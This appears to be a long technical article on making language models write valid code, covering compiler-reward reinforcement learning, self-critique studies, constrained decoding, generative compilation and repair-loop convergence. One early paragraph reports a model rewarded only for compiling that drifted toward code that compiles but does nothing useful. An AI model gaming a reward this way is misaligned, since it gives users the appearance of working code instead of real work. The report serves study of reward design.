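Suppose a model writes eight programs, two of them compile, and the reward is 1 for compiling and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each program that compiles gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

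This is an obstacle on hard tasks. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, calls execution the most faithful reward for code generation wherever a compiler or unit tests can supply it, but notes that this feedback is often sparse. *RLPF* (2026) deals with the problem by grading failures. An answer without a usable program gets a reward of −0.05, a program that doesn't compile gets 0, one that crashes gets +0.05, and one that runs but gives the wrong output gets +0.10. Eight failed answers in a group can therefore still get different rewards.

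*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes a finer-grained reward for agents that edit code in many steps. Besides the reward for completing the task, the agent receives a reward after each step that depends partly on the change in the number of diagnostics. An edit that introduces five errors loses roughly as much reward as a later edit would gain by removing them, so a model gains little by breaking code and then fixing it.

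Successful compilation is a poor reward by itself, because code can compile without doing anything useful, as an empty function does. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), a model rewarded only for compiling quickly improved its compile rate, but the rate then fell. Meanwhile, the share of programs that both compiled and passed a semantic check stagnated or fell slightly. Adding a semantic reward steadily improved that share and stabilised the compile rate. Code that compiles but does nothing useful is harmless in a repair loop with fixed weights, because the model isn't rewarded for it, but training can reinforce it.

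After training, the skill is in the weights, so generating a file takes no extra computation. The user gives up the guarantee, though, because training makes valid code more likely without ensuring that any particular output is valid. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) reports on such training for React, a library for building web interfaces, with a compiler as one source of reward. One small model reached a compile rate above 90% and two others reached 60% to 70%, so even the best would leave a user with some files that don't compile.

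### The dispute over self-critique

Training affects a model's first attempt, but researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether the model can then improve that attempt by rereading it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) makes the case that it can. Its method uses one model to write an answer, criticise it, and rewrite it in light of the criticism. The prompt keeps all earlier versions and criticisms, and the process stops after at most four rounds. The examples in the prompt encourage criticism that names a specific fault and a remedy, such as replacing a slow loop with a formula.

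Across seven tasks, the method raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. With GPT-4, the share of programs made faster rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and a code readability score rose from 27.4 to 56.2. A compiler could not have given advice on readability, so this somewhat supports the claim that models can judge more than validity. But the readability score is weak evidence because GPT-4 itself judged whether the variables had suitable names.

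In mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, the gain was 0.2 points. ChatGPT's criticism was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When an outside source indicated whether the model's answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that much of the reported success of self-correction came from flaws in the experiments. Some studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Without the correct answers, GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-critique and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, because being asked to review its answer often led it to choose another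 plausible option.

Huang and colleagues objected to Self-Refine's prompts. In one task, the model had to write text containing up to 30 given concepts, but only the criticism prompt clearly asked for all of them. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, better than any of the refined results, and self-critique lowered the score to 75.1. Part of the apparent self-correction had therefore come from the clearer instruction in the criticism prompt.

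Later evidence is more favourable to self-critique, at least when the model has explicit rules to apply. Bohnet and colleagues, whose method sharply raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's Blocksworld score, gave the model the conditions and effects of each action and told it to go through the plan action by action, keeping track of the state, which is essentially VAL's procedure carried out in prose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5% with the same method, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld.

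Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found a similar pattern with five more recent models. One of their tasks was to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them is easy. A second look removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. The models almost never changed a correct answer to a wrong one on this task (2.1% of cases at most), but did so up to 13% of the time on harder reasoning questions.

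Although Stav and colleagues didn't test code, their results suggest that self-critique may be most reliable for questions with explicit rules, such as whether code is valid. But a compiler answers that question exactly, and usually with much less computation than a second pass through a large model.

Reasoning models complicate the dispute because they already reread their work within a single response. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 mathematics responses from each of eight reasoning models, finding where each response first reached a possible answer and what the model did after that. More than 90% of the later reflections confirmed the first answer, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

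Reasoning may still catch slips, since the method can't count mistakes that a model corrects before its first answer. The team's training experiment supports relying on the model. Models fine-tuned on texts with more reflection scored about four points higher, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

A model may also have a skill that it seldom uses. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most of the models tested often failed to correct errors in their own output, although they corrected the same kind of errors when they came from outside. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text closed 89% of this gap on average, without further training. Reasoning models often produce such words unprompted, but popular fine-tuning data for other models contains hardly any.

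Self-critique can also waste tokens. Verma tested small models on short Python tasks, returning each failed program with its test results. When the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also had to explain the failure in prose, it used 345,000 output tokens instead of 129,000 and still solved 68.8% of the tasks.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and found that nearly all new systems for refining text base their criticism on something external, such as execution, retrieval or a solver. Papers on unaided self-correction have become rare.

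### Rare languages, changed libraries and long files

The case for relying on the model is weakest where training data is scarce. Yang and colleagues inspected all 1,882 failures of their own model on the nine industrial benchmarks. On RealBench, a set of realistic chip-design tasks in Verilog, 71% of the failures involved errors such as malformed numbers, wrong port declarations or mismatched widths. On a benchmark of microcontroller programs, 47% were link errors, in which the code called library functions that didn't exist or had a different type. In Triton, a language for graphics processors, a third of the failures came from undefined names. These are shares of failures, not of all outputs, but Yang and colleagues had trained the model specifically for this work, with compiler feedback.

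More training can help if the language has a checker. *From Reasoning to Code* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for Prolog, a logic programming language with relatively little public code. The model receives small rewards for putting its reasoning, code and query in the right places, and further rewards when the code works. Training still requires a Prolog system to run the code.

Recently changed libraries present a different problem, because the model's knowledge was correct when training ended. If a library has since renamed a function, the model is still most likely to write the old name, and it relies on the same outdated knowledge when it critiques its own code. Current documentation in the prompt can fix this, but then the correction comes from outside the model. A compiler for a typed language checks the code against the installed version of the library and rejects the old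 name at once.

Even in a familiar language, longer files are more likely to contain an invalid line. As in the earlier calculation for tokens, if each line is valid with probability p, independently of the others, a file of n lines has no invalid line with probability p^n.

| Valid lines | 100-line file free of errors | 1,000-line file | 10,000 lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
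| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To write 99% of its 1,000-line files without an invalid line, a model could get only about one line in 100,000 wrong. Better models do move the problem to longer programs, since cutting the error rate per line to a tenth allows programs ten times as long at the same risk.

Assuming that errors are independent makes the figures too pessimistic. A model that has the wrong name for a function will probably use it everywhere, which produces many invalid lines in one file and none in others. If invalid lines came in groups of five, the same 99.9% rate of valid lines would leave about 82% of 1,000-line files free of errors. The other 18% would each contain a cluster of errors with a common cause, which a single diagnostic could be enough to identify.

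## The case for checking code while it is being written

When a model makes a mistake early in a file, it may write later code that depends on the mistake. A compiler that runs only on finished files can't report the error until the model has written the last line. In the logging function `fmt_msg`, the borrow conflict becomes unavoidable in the middle of line 4, but the model completes the function before the compiler runs.

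Half a short function is little to lose, but most files are longer. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues examined 961 files that recent models had written without feedback and that did not compile. On average, a fatal error was detectable a third of the way through the file, so the model wrote the other two-thirds after the program was already beyond saving. (A repair can often reuse some of that text, which makes the waste smaller than it sounds.)

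Late feedback can also contain many error messages, because one mistake can trigger many of them. In the same study, compiler reports on finished files contained 13.8 diagnostics on average, and some reports on code translated from C contained several hundred. The model then has to identify which diagnostic describes the cause.

Some researchers want to check the partial program while the model is still writing. The older method, constrained decoding, blocks any token that would make it impossible to complete a valid program. A newer one, generative compilation, lets the model write freely but interrupts it with a diagnostic when an error appears.

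### How constrained decoding works

An ordinary compiler is no use for this, because it rejects every unfinished program. A function without its closing brace is invalid even if everything in it so far is right. Constrained decoding needs a prefix checker, which decides whether a partial program can still become valid. If L is the set of valid programs, the prefix checker should accept exactly the texts in the set

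L^p = { s : some text s′ exists such that s ∘ s′ is in L }.

In most languages, `total = (3 +` belongs to this set because adding `4);` completes it, but `total = (3 + ;` does not, because nothing written after the semicolon can repair it.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, describe the procedure as a small change to the usual way of generating text:

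1. Generation starts from an empty program, or from a given function header that belongs to L^p.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one.
3. The prefix checker tests the program with that token added. If the result belongs to L^p, the software appends the token and returns to step 2.
4. Otherwise, the software sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the others so that they add up to one, and draws again. The model does not have to run again for this.
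5. The software accepts the end marker only when the program is already in L, and then returns the program.

The guarantee follows by induction, since the program starts in L^p and every step keeps it there. The procedure cannot get stuck, because a program in L^p either is complete, so the end marker is allowed, or has a valid continuation. The vocabulary includes all common characters as single tokens, so the first character of that continuation is always available. The procedure returns a program only at step 5, so every program it returns is valid.

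A model whose code is checked as it writes may still never finish a program. It can keep lengthening an expression without ever making a valid ending impossible, so real systems stop after a fixed time or number of tokens. The program may then be unfinished and fail to compile.

### Constraining syntax

For syntax alone, a parser can serve as the prefix checker. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that the parser only has to reject a text as soon as it reads a symbol that rules out every valid ending. The main difficulty is that a parser reads whole names, keywords and brackets, whereas a language model's token may contain part of a name or several symbols at once.

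*SynCode* (2024) presents a system for Python, Go, SQL and JSON that handles tokens that don't line up with the words and symbols of the language. Suppose a model has written `def is` in Python and the next candidate token is `_prime():`. That token finishes the name `is_prime`, opens and closes a pair of parentheses, and adds a colon. The next token can also change how the preceding text should be read. For example, `ret` looks like a variable name until the token `urn` turns it into the keyword `return`. SynCode therefore treats the last piece of text as undecided and looks up which tokens could follow in a table it builds in advance for each grammar and model. For Python and Go, building the table took at most about ten minutes and less than 2 GB of memory.

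With three small models, SynCode removed 91% to 99% of syntax errors in Python and Go. The remaining errors were all in programs that reached the token limit before they were complete. But the programs were hardly more likely to work. LLaMA-7B solved 11.5% of Python tasks on its first attempt, up from 11.2%, and WizardCoder-1B stayed at 20.0%.

The gains were larger in JSON, where much of the task is getting the format right. Llama-2-7B-chat produced unusable output for 98 of 100 requests, mostly because it put prose before and after the data. Explicitly asking for JSON reduced the failures to 41, and SynCode reduced them to zero. With the small Gemma 2 2B model, the share of outputs with the requested fields and data types rose from 41% to 99%, although SynCode enforced only JSON's general grammar.

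### Constraining types

Syntax errors are a small share of compile errors in languages with type rules. Mündler and colleagues collected programs written by six open models in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, and found that 6% of the compile errors were syntactic and the other 94% were failed type checks. They therefore built a prefix checker that also tracks which names the program has declared and what type each has.

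Unfinished expressions make it hard to check code while it is being written. In one example, the variable `num` holds a number and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` takes a string, so passing `num` itself would be a type error, but the code can still be completed correctly. The prefix checker searches the operations that TypeScript allows on a number and finds that `num.toString()` would produce a string. It therefore permits `.toString()` and blocks `, 10)`, the continuation that CodeLlama 34B had originally written, which would have passed a number. A grammar check alone would have allowed both continuations.

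Mündler and colleagues tested the method on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with tests. When the models wrote functions from descriptions or translated them from Python, type constraints reduced compile errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. Removing every syntax error would have reduced them by only 9.0% and 4.9%. Relative to the original rate, the share of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5% for new functions and 5.0% for translations. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%.

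Type constraints can also be used inside a repair loop. When the models received a failed program with its compiler error, writing the repair under these constraints raised the share of correct repairs by a relative 37% on average.

The first token drawn was acceptable in 99.4% of cases, which limited the time spent on checking. The median time per task still rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

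To get these results, the team kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used constraints only to replace those that failed, because the prefix checker covered only part of TypeScript. The constraints therefore could not have broken a program that already compiled. The failed programs also got a second attempt, which the unconstrained models did not, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds even without constraints.

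### When constraints make code worse

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, repeated the test with constraints on every program. They used the same six models and generated about 104,000 programs. Unconstrained models passed more tests in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and randomness setting, and the difference was statistically significant in 22 of them. These are the HumanEval results at the least random setting:

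| Model | Passed tests, unconstrained | Passed tests, constrained | Compiled, unconstrained | Compiled, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |

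For four of the six models, the method that guarantees valid code produced fewer programs that compiled. Many constrained programs did not reach a valid end within the limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens.

A prefix checker can be wrong in two ways. It is unsound if it accepts a partial program that has no valid ending, and incomplete if it rejects one that does. (*SynCode* uses the two terms the other way round.) The TypeScript checker was designed to be sound, because the guarantee depends on that, but it was incomplete. For example, it rejected calls to functions defined later in the file, which TypeScript allows. When a model was about to write such a call, the constraint forced it to produce code it would rarely write otherwise, and it often failed to recover. Mündler and colleagues had seen similar failures. In one, the constraint blocked CodeLlama from using a nonexistent `.sort` member,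 and the model wrote an endless chain of `.toString()` and `.split('')` instead.

Timeouts can't account for all the harm. At most 3.5% of Qwen2.5 32B's constrained programs in the table hit a limit, yet the share that passed their tests fell by ten percentage points, so some of the programs that finished must also have been worse.

Biagiola and colleagues varied how much of a language's syntax the prefix checker covered. Constraining generation with a complete checker increased functional correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. With incomplete checkers, correctness fell by as much as 97%. Fine-tuning the models on code that satisfied the TypeScript constraints reduced time-limit failures by 53% to 73% and narrowed the gap with unconstrained generation.

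### Distorted probabilities

Even a perfect prefix checker changes which valid programs a model is likely to write. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. Suppose the model gives all 32 strings the same probability, but a string starting with 0 can continue only with 0. That leaves 17 valid strings, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1, and each should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

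Constrained decoding gives a different result. Either first digit can lead to a valid string, so it draws 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0 it blocks every 1, so it produces 00000 half the time. Each of the other 16 strings has a probability of 1/32, or about 3%.

*AdapTrack* (2025) states the property that constrained decoding violates here. For any two valid texts s and s′, the constraint should leave their relative probability unchanged:

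P(s | valid) / P(s′ | valid) = P(s) / P(s′).

In the example, the ratio of 00000 to 11111 should be 1, but constrained decoding makes it 16. The prefix test checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write it. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the result as amplifying improbable texts, because constrained decoding keeps its opening tokens even when most of what the model would write after them is invalid.

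A checker that runs only on finished text does not cause this distortion. If the system samples whole strings and discards the invalid ones, the valid strings keep their relative probabilities. Blind resampling does the same for programs if it continues until the compiler accepts one. It would need about two attempts on average in the binary example, but it could need a great many for a long program in a strict language.

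To correct the distortion exactly, the software would have to add up the probabilities of all valid continuations at every step, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. *GrammarRL* instead trains the model by reinforcement learning under the grammar constraint, so that the model adapts to it. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method for sampling from distributions that are hard to compute directly.

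### Silent rejection and other costs

In `fmt_msg`, a constrained model would write the faulty second line as before, since the program can still become valid. It would also write `let prio = tag`, because `tag` could be the start of a longer name, such as a function defined further down. The prefix checker would then block the full stop in `tag.starts_with`, since that would commit the program to the conflicting reference. The best repair is to copy the header in line 2, but the model can't go back to that line. It has to continue with some unlikely name that starts with "tag". Constrained decoding checks every token but never gives the model a diagnostic, so the model gets no explanation of why the full stop was blocked.

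*ITERGEN* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2025) removed part of this restriction by letting generation move backwards. A grammar can ensure that a database query is well formed, but it doesn't contain the names of the tables and columns in a given database. ITERGEN pauses whenever the model writes a table or column name and looks it up in the database's description. If the name isn't there, it deletes only that name and the model tries again, with a small penalty on the tokens it has already tried. Queries were 18.5% more accurate on average than with SynCode. The model still isn't told why a name was rejected, and somebody has to program each check.

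Having to write new checks is a much larger obstacle for a full programming language. An ordinary compiler can't judge partial programs, so developers must implement the language's rules a second time. The prefix checker for part of TypeScript took more than 11,000 lines of Python, and the full TypeScript compiler has over 427,000 lines. The compiler-related part of Rust's code has more than 600,000 lines. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues know of no constrained decoding system for Rust's borrowing rules.

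Constrained decoding also requires access to the model's token probabilities and control over sampling. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only the generated tokens, so a customer can't add a Rust checker to the decoding step. The companies can build constraints into their own services, and some have done so for JSON.

### Closing a partial program so that a compiler can read it

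In July 2026, Mündler-Sasahara and three other members of the six-person team that built the TypeScript system introduced generative compilation. It turns each partial program into a complete one and runs the ordinary compiler on that, so the compiler doesn't have to be rewritten to handle partial programs. The program that completes the code, which they call a sealor, keeps what the model has written wherever that is safe, drops fragments whose meaning is not yet determined, and fills the gaps with placeholders.

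For `fmt_msg`, the decisive moment comes when the model has written `let prio = tag.` in line 4. The sealor keeps the first three lines unchanged and ends the function like this (the comments are additions):

```rust
    &tag;         // all that is certain about "let prio = tag."
    hole_val()    // stands for any value of the right type
}
```

The sealor applies three rules here. It keeps only a reference to `tag`, because the code after the dot hasn't been written yet. It drops `let prio =`, because the value to store is incomplete. It closes the function with a brace and adds `hole_val()` as the string the function must return. The compiler accepts this placeholder wherever a value is needed. Nobody runs the sealed program, so the placeholder doesn't have to compute anything.

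The Rust compiler finds that `tag` still refers to `msg` after the call to `drain` and rejects the function with a message similar to the one it gives for the finished version. The placeholder can't have caused the error, so the conflict must already be in the model's code. The system translates the line positions in the message back to the partial program and stops the model. Then it adds the partial program and the diagnostic to the prompt and restarts generation. The model never receives the sealed version. In this example, it makes the same repair as before by copying the header in line 2.

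If the model is halfway through writing a loop and has just moved a value out of a variable, the Rust compiler would normally report an error, because the variable would be empty on the second pass. But the model may be about to refill it. The sealor therefore ends the unfinished loop body with a second placeholder, which the compiler treats as the point where execution stops, so no second pass takes place. The system also suppresses certain errors until the file is complete, such as those caused by calling a function that the model may define later.

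The sealor runs alongside the model and needs only the model's text as it arrives, which commercial services already supply. If the model writes faster than the compiler checks, the system skips to the newest version of the program. The sealor has about 5,000 lines of code.

### What the proofs cover

Generative compilation uses the same definitions of soundness and completeness for partial programs, but reverses their importance. With C for the compiler and S for the sealor, it accepts a partial program c when C accepts S(c). The two properties are then:

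- The sealor is complete if the compiler accepts S(c) whenever c has a valid ending.
- The sealor is sound if c has a valid ending whenever the compiler accepts S(c).

Constrained decoding must be sound at every token, because it can't undo a token. In generative compilation, a missed dead end only delays the diagnostic, since a later check or the final compiler run will catch it. A false alarm does more harm, because the model would discard good code and try to fix an error that isn't there. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues therefore aimed for completeness everywhere and soundness where it was easy to achieve. No program can achieve both everywhere for languages with sufficiently expressive rules, because the general problem is undecidable.

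They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove these properties for a Featherweight Rust sealor. This miniature language has integers, variables, blocks, assignments, heap memory and Rust's rules for moving and borrowing values, but no conditionals or loops. The sealor is complete for every text. It is sound immediately after the semicolon that ends each statement, but in the middle of a statement it may miss a dead end, such as an attempt to copy a variable whose value has been moved. While writing the proofs, the team found and corrected several mistakes in the published rules of Featherweight Rust.

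For real Rust, the team gives only informal arguments, one language feature at a time. The proofs also cover only the verdict. They don't show that a diagnostic describes a real fault in the model's code, although the team observed that diagnostics did in practice.

A bug in the sealor could interrupt the model for no reason, but it couldn't let an invalid program through, because the ordinary compiler still checks the finished file.

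### Feedback during writing compared with feedback afterwards

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on two Rust tasks. The models translated C libraries into Rust, file by file, and wrote small programs using libraries whose functions had recently changed, so the models' knowledge of them was likely to be out of date. In one condition, the models received compiler feedback only on finished files. In the other, they could also receive it while writing, for up to ten restarts, after which they used any remaining attempts as in the first condition. Both conditions allowed up to 20 attempts in total for translation and 15 for the changed libraries.

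In each cell of the table, the first figure is for feedback after completion and the second is for feedback during writing as well.

| Model | Translation: compile errors | Translation: passed tests | Changed libraries: compile errors | Changed libraries: passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.5% → 2.6% | 61.0% → 62.3% | 6.7% → 0.0% | 85.0% → 86.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.9% → 1.8% | 61.0% → 61.8% | 13.3% → 3.3% | 75.0% → 80.0% |
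| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.0% → 10.5% | 50.4% → 52.2% | 16.7% → 13.3% | 78.3% → 80.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38.6% → 11.0% | 39.9% → 53.9% | 13.3% → 3.3% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 17.1% → 15.4% | 51.3% → 50.4% | 45.0% → 16.7% | 53.3% → 71.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 13.2% → 12.7% | 54.8% → 53.1% | 21.7% → 15.0% | 68.3% → 71.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 36.0% → 35.1% | 30.3% → 33.3% | 43.3% → 43.3% | 48.3% → 41.7% |

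The average rate of compile errors fell from 20.7% to 13.1%. The rate fell in 13 of the 14 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. Nine of the decreases were statistically significant.

The gain in working programs was smaller and less even. The average share of programs that passed their tests rose from 59.5% to 63.0%, and two-thirds of that gain came from two results, Kimi on translation and GLM on the changed libraries. The share fell slightly for GLM and the large Qwen model on translation. It fell more for the small Qwen model on the changed libraries, from 29 of 60 programs to 25, though a difference of that size could be chance. Small models may be less able to use the early messages. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen used up its ten early restarts in about 41% of tasks, and the weaker models often wrote the same faulty opening again.

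The early reports were shorter, averaging 5.5 diagnostics instead of 13.8, and 65% of them contained only one or two distinct diagnostics, compared with 40% of the later reports. When the team replayed the 961 faulty files at a typical writing speed, generative compilation reported errors a median of 3 lines after their location, compared with 14 lines for a simpler version that checked each function on completion and 89 lines for a compiler run at the end of the file. Some errors, mostly undefined names, still took far longer to appear because the model could still have defined those names later in the file.

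Interrupting the model also saved time overall. Compared with no feedback, feedback after completion added an average of 233 seconds per task, while generative compilation added 135. Most of the saving came from models that needed many attempts, and the time hardly changed for Opus 4.8.

The translation tasks were unusually hard. The team ran GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.8 without feedback on a benchmark of 100 libraries and kept only the 20 or so that the models could not solve. Early feedback would have less to improve on everyday code, where a strong model's output often compiles at the first attempt.

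Over the first three restarts, feedback on finished files fixed more programs per restart than feedback during writing, because each report covered every error in the file. Feedback during writing moved ahead from the fourth restart, and after seven restarts the share of programs that compiled was 4.4 percentage points higher with it.

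## Whether repeated repair converges on valid output

In the Rust experiments, each model had up to 15 or 20 attempts at a task, and some programs still never compiled. Whether more attempts would have fixed them depends on how the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. The loop will eventually produce valid output if that chance stays at some fixed level above zero, but further attempts are useless once it drops to zero.

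### The simplest case

Suppose that every attempt, including the first, has the same probability p of passing the checker, whatever happened before. The probability that n attempts in a row all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of success within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each repair attempt has the same probability p of producing valid output, independent of earlier attempts, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3, this is 66% for three attempts and 97% for ten. For any p above zero, it approaches 100% as n grows.

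If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts, E, is 1/p. The loop always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p that attempt fails and the loop is back where it started, with E more attempts to go on average. Therefore E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which simplifies to E = 1/p. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts needs 3.3 attempts on average, and one that succeeds on 1% needs 100.

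How a repair loop converges depends on whether a checker stops it, because a loop that stops at the first valid text can't lose that text in a later round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed the case without a checker in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. If a is the chance that a right answer survives a round of revision, and b is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, accuracy settles at b / (1 − a + b), whatever it was at the start. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, it settles at 75%, where the model spoils as many right answers in each round as it repairs wrong ones.

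A perfect checker makes a equal to 1 and raises the ceiling to 100%. When Yang and colleagues gave models such a checker, accuracy converged on 100%. But half of the eight datasets in their study consist of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, where repeated guessing eventually hits the answer. Guessing is less likely to produce a program that satisfies a compiler, because a program can be wrong in far more ways.

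### The 4/δ theorem

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a longer process, in which a language model helps to prove that a program is correct. The paper divides this process into four stages: the model writes the code, a compiler accepts it, the model supplies loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop), and a logic solver completes the proof. Each attempt passes the current stage with probability δ. If it fails, the repair loop tries the same stage again.

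Every stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the four together take 4/δ. For any δ above zero, the process finishes with probability 1. Simulated runs of the model give an idea of the spread:

| δ | Average attempts (4/δ) | 99% of runs finished within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 97 attempts |
| 0.3 | 13.3 | 30 attempts |
| 0.5 | 8 | 17 attempts |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 7 attempts |

If the stages differ in difficulty, the average number of attempts is the sum of 1/δ over the stages, where δ is each stage's success rate per attempt. A stage with a 10% success rate therefore adds ten attempts on average, however easy the others are.

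The average number of attempts is 4/δ, though Dantas and colleagues present this as a worst-case ceiling for planning. At δ = 0.1, about 42% of runs need more than 40 attempts. One equation in the paper also gives the average as 4/δ − 3, which can't be right, because at δ = 1 a single attempt would have to pass all four stages. The formula for setting time limits has a more serious error. It makes the chance of needing more than k attempts shrink in proportion to (1 − δ)^k, which ignores the many ways to spread the failures over four stages. At δ = 0.5, the formula puts the chance of needing more than 17 attempts below 0.01%. The true figure for this model is 0.64%, roughly a hundred times higher.

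The larger problem is that the evidence comes from a simulation with no language model. Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 trials, all of which ended in a verified program. For each trial, a script drew four random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes and added them up. The whole campaign took about a tenth of a second of computing time. The results closely match the theorem, which confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence that language models behave this way. The paper nevertheless concludes that such systems "will virtually always converge", though it lists tests with real models as future work.

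The paper cites published success rates between 0.36 and 0.88 as typical values of δ. These rates come from different systems doing different jobs, and most are the share of tasks that a system solved at its first attempt. A model that solves half its tasks at the first attempt might have a 50% chance on each task, or it might be certain to solve one half and unable to solve the other. The theorem requires something like the first case, and in the second, retries would not solve any more tasks.

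### How a repair can fail to make progress

The theorem assumes that retries are independent. In a repair loop, each attempt depends on the last, because the failed text is in the prompt and models tend to copy it. A model that misreads a diagnostic gets nearly the same text and the same message in the next round, so it may well make the same wrong change again. A diagnostic that points to a symptom rather than its cause can make this more likely. Even a repair that looks right locally can cause new errors elsewhere, according to *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of compile errors from real projects.

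Two errors can also alternate. Suppose a Rust program contains these lines, where the function `store` takes a string:

```rust
store(name);             // moves the string into store
println!("{}", name);    // error: name no longer has a value
```

The model may instead pass a reference, `store(&name)`. The compiler then reports mismatched types, because `store` takes a string, not a reference to one. If the prompt contains only this latest message, the obvious repair is to delete the ampersand, which brings back the first error. Both diagnostics are accurate, and each repair removes the error it targets. The solution is to pass a copy, `store(name.clone())`, but the reason is clear only from both errors together. If the software always picks the most probable token, a loop that returns to an earlier prompt will repeat the cycle until it reaches its limit.

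The theorem also rules out a return to an earlier stage, but in practice a change meant to help the proof can stop the program from compiling.

Other repairs make progress but appear to make none. The compiler runs its checks one after another, and Rust checks borrowing only in code that has passed the type checks. Fixing one error may therefore reveal others that were already there. In the port of the Bun project to Rust, covered later, about 16,000 errors appeared this way.

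*Fixing Rust Compilation Errors using LLMs* (Deligiannis, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a repair that took two rounds. A function looked up an entry in a shared table and returned a reference to it. The lock protecting the table was released when the function ended, so the compiler rejected the reference. GPT-4 changed the function to return a shared pointer, which can safely outlive the lock. The compiler then reported mismatched types, because the table was still declared as holding plain values. In the next round GPT-4 changed the declaration, and the program compiled. The first repair was correct and made half of the necessary changes, but the number of errors stayed at one after it.

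Hidden errors delay convergence but don't prevent it. If a program has k layers of errors and each round removes a layer with probability p, the loop needs k/p rounds on average, which is the 4/δ formula with k in place of 4 and p in place of δ. But nobody knows k in advance. A limit of three rounds would end the loop before a program with five layers was valid, even if the model made every repair correctly.

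Repair is less likely to converge when the model lacks a fact that the error message doesn't supply. In *Iterative Refinement of Project-Level Code Context for Precise Code Generation*, Bi, Wan and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write a function that improves an image, as part of an existing Python project. The model called `reduce_noise`, a plausible name, but the project's function was `denoising.denoise`. An error message can report that `reduce_noise` is undefined, but it doesn't give the right name, so the model could keep inventing names indefinitely.

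Such errors are common in code that has to fit into a project. Bi and colleagues analysed the failed programs among ten candidates for each of 230 tasks. Undefined names and wrongly used functions accounted for 21% of the errors in stand-alone functions and 64% of those in project code. Their system, CoCoGen, turns the error message into a database query, finds the relevant definition in the project and adds it to the next prompt. For functions that depended on the project, it raised the share of programs passing their tests by more than 80% in relative terms. The extra rounds helped because each could bring in new information. Blinn and colleagues also found that supplying the relevant type definitions had a particularly large effect. A coding agent that searches the project's files may find the definition without such a system.

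### Why the curve flattens

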